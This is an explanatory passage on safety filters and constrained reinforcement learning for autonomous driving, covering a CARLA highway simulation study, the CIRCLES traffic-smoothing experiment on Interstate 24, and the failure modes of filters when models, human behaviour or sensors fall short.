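### A filter and a Lagrangian constraint on a simulated highway

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares filtering with constrained training. Its policies learned in the CARLA simulator to choose whether to speed up, slow down, hold speed or change lanes. One policy learned from a reward for speed with penalties for collisions. Another was trained with the Lagrangian method. A third used an action check that carried out the command with the highest predicted return among those that kept a safe braking distance.

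The table gives the share of test trips without a collision. In the tests in the last three rows, nearby cars sometimes forced their way into the lane of the car the policy controlled.

| Task | Reward alone | Lagrangian | Action check | Yan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane driving | 8.6% | 96.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Merging | 97.3% | 57.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Exiting | 62.1% | 40.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
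| Two-lane, forced lane changes | 5.0% | 37.9% | 38.0% | 92.9% |
| Merging, forced lane changes | 62.0% | 48.7% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| Exiting, forced lane changes | 27.5% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 92.7% |

In ordinary traffic, the action check almost eliminated collisions, even during training, when the policy trained on the reward alone crashed in every episode. The Lagrangian policy was safer than the reward-only policy in three of the six tasks and less safe in the other three. As in He's comparison of robots, when a constrained method does worse than an unconstrained one, the result probably reflects the method's settings more than a problem with constraints in general. Yan and colleagues were also comparing the Lagrangian policy with their own method.

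The action check did much worse when other cars forced their way in. On the two-lane road, the share of trips without a collision fell from 100% to 38%. A safe braking distance protects against a car ahead that brakes, but not against a car alongside that swerves into the gap. Some of those collisions may have been unavoidable by the time the other car moved.

The car also often avoided collisions without completing its task. With the action check, it avoided collisions on 99.7% of ordinary exiting trips but took the exit on only 42.3%. The Lagrangian policy never took the exit.

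Yan's method uses the same kind of safety test but has up to 11 networks, each trained to choose from a different set of commands. If the test rejects the first network's choice, a network that has learned to drive without that command chooses next. A filter that instead takes the policy's second choice relies on a part of the network that training may have neglected. Without the extra networks, the method avoided collisions on only 38.8% of two-lane trips with forced lane changes, about the same as the action check.

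Even the full method needs a rule for situations where every command fails the test. If the cars ahead and behind are both too close and a lane change is unsafe, the method's table of permitted commands lists only "hold speed". Holding speed may be a reasonable last resort, but the braking-distance rule does not establish that it is safe.

All of this took place in simulation, and the simulator gave the policy the exact position of every vehicle. The policy's car could not exceed 10 m/s, which is very slow for a highway. At 30 m/s, with the braking rate that Yan and colleagues assume, the car would need 75 metres to stop, but it could detect vehicles only within 50 metres.

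### 100 cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium tested 100 automated cars in rush hour on Interstate 24 in Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These waves begin when one driver brakes, the next has to brake harder, and so on until cars further back stop. Transport Topics' *Experiment Shows AI in Connected Cars Eased Rush Hour Congestion* reports that the cars drove in loops on a 15-mile stretch from about 6 to 9:45 each morning. Over five days they covered 22,752 miles (about 36,600 km).

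Only some of the controllers came from reinforcement learning, so a result for the whole fleet can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) says the researchers tested both controllers derived from mathematical models and controllers developed with AI tools. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes the learned controllers. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a controller that involved no learning and ran on a single car.

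The learned controllers also had a much narrower task than the policies trained in CARLA. According to *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), the system controlled only the cars' movement along the road, so it did not choose lanes or steer around obstacles.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the details of a learned controller that they developed for this highway. The network receives the car's speed, the speed and distance of the car in front, and estimates of the traffic ahead. It outputs an acceleration, and fixed rules limit what it can do:

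| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | Between −3 and 1.5 m/s² |
| Speed | Between 0 and 35 m/s |
| Largest gap | 120 metres or six seconds of driving, whichever is longer. Beyond it, the car accelerates at 1.5 m/s² |
| Smallest gap | Six seconds to collision, with the car's own speed deliberately overstated. At or below it, the car brakes at 3 m/s² |

These rules were active during training, and the reward penalised the network whenever the gap went outside the permitted range. The reward also penalised fuel use, hard acceleration and long gaps, but used the gap rules rather than a separate term to discourage collisions.

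When both cars drive at 30 m/s, the smallest permitted gap is 30 metres. This is enough if the car in front brakes gently, but not if it makes an emergency stop at 8 m/s². Even if the automated car starts braking at the same instant, at its limit of 3 m/s², it hits the car in front about 3.5 seconds later, still travelling at nearly 20 m/s. The gap rule therefore could not have been the only protection on a real highway. Lichtlé and colleagues say they add an explicit safety layer when they deploy the controller.

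The cars and their drivers provided further protection. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) explains that some car models accepted direct requests for torque or acceleration, while others accepted only a new setting for their adaptive cruise control. In the second group, the manufacturer's cruise control still managed the distance to the car in front. According to *Control of multi-agent systems*, all the cars ran at level 2 autonomy, which means that a human driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over.

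### What the highway test measured

Almost 300 cameras on roadside poles recorded the traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* measured how much speeds varied along the cars' paths, and reports that one automated car could efficiently dissipate a stop-and-go wave in open traffic. This result comes from a real road, but the car used the controller that did not involve learning. Transport Topics reports that the experiment as a whole eased congestion.

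The fuel savings Lichtlé and colleagues report come from simulation. They replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24 for the first car in a line of 200 and simulated the cars behind it. With 4% of the cars automated and lane changes allowed, average miles per gallon rose by between 6% and 15%, depending on the recording. In the case with the largest rise, 15.4%, the cars used about 13% less fuel for the same distance, and the road carried 5% fewer vehicles.

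Several features of the simulation could make real savings smaller. The road was flat, and the simulated drivers followed a model whose settings make waves grow at speeds below 18 m/s. The expected share of automated cars on the highway was lower than in the simulation, at about 1–3%. Lichtlé and colleagues say measuring the benefit on real vehicles requires further field tests.

The test provides little evidence of how safe the learned controllers would be by themselves. Even if none of the cars had crashed in 36,600 km, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the fleet's crash rate was below one per 12,200 km. That result would also depend on the safety layers and human drivers. To assess the controllers alone, we would need to know how often the safety layers and drivers intervened and what would have happened if they had not.

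However, the task suited reinforcement learning well because, as in drone racing, the behavior that earned reward was mostly also safe. To smooth a traffic wave, a car has to leave a gap and avoid sudden braking, and both also make a rear-end collision less likely.

### When the filter's model is wrong

A filter predicts the future from a model, so it can pass a dangerous command if the model is wrong. In the earlier example of the car 15 metres behind the parked van, a wet road might limit braking to 4 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² the model assumes. The filter would still let the car hold its speed for half a second. The car would then have 10 metres left but need 12.5 to stop, and it would hit the van at about 4.5 m/s.

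A designer can assume weak braking from the start. If the filter's model had assumed a deceleration of 4 m/s², the filter would have required immediate braking, and the car would have stopped in time. But the car would also keep longer gaps on dry roads. At 30 m/s, the stopping distance in the model rises from 75 to 112.5 metres, and on a busy motorway other drivers will move into a gap of that size. Guerrier and colleagues describe less conservative methods, including barrier functions that adapt as the car learns more about its own behaviour, and statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction.

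Other people's behaviour is harder to model. A filter designed only for normal behaviour fails when people behave abnormally, as the forced lane changes showed. If it is designed for anything people might do, no gap beside another car counts as safe, and the vehicle freezes like the robot in Trautman's cafeteria. The designer therefore has to choose which behaviour the car must handle safely, and a guarantee covers only that behaviour.

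### When the filter intervenes too often

A safety filter added to a policy after training may work badly with it. If the policy has learned to pass close behind parked vans, it will keep proposing to accelerate, and the filter will keep braking. The car then spends its time in situations that the policy would never have reached alone and has little training for, such as creeping along just behind an obstacle.

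Researchers usually respond by training with the filter active, so that the policy experiences the filter's interventions. Isele, Lichtlé and Yan all did this. *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also reports that a short-horizon safety check made learning more efficient in simulation, because it reduced crashes and therefore restarts.

A policy trained with a filter can learn to leave all the braking to it if training doesn't penalize interventions. Evans's penalty for each intervention and Lichtlé's penalty for gaps outside the permitted range both address this. But a policy trained behind a good filter also encounters few emergencies, so it may not have learned how to respond if the filter fails on the road.

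Some designers remove the filter after training, as Evans did with the small car and Yang and colleagues did with their humanoid robot. The policy may have learned from the filter, but removing the filter also removes the safety guarantee. Leaving it in place has little downside if the policy rarely triggers it, and the number of interventions is then a useful measure of how much the policy still depends on it.

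### When the sensors miss something

A filter cannot brake for a cyclist the sensors have not detected. If the policy and the filter use the same sensor data, one missed detection causes both to fail. Giving the filter separate sensors helps if a camera is faulty, but not if the cyclist is behind a wall.

For hidden objects, the filter can limit the speed so that the car can always stop within the distance it can see. Suppose that it can see 10 metres past the corner of a van, takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s². The highest speed $v$ that satisfies

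$$0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{12} \le 10$$

is about 8.4 m/s, or 30 km/h. This is enough for something that is standing still 10 metres away. It does not protect a child who runs out 3 metres ahead, for whom the same rule would require about 13 km/h past every parked van.

A human supervisor can notice things that the filter's model leaves out, such as a ball rolling into the road or a pedestrian looking at a phone. Kendall's car moved slowly enough on its private road for a person to catch every mistake. But a car at 30 m/s travels 30 metres in the second a driver may need to react, so the software has to handle dangers that arise too quickly for the driver.
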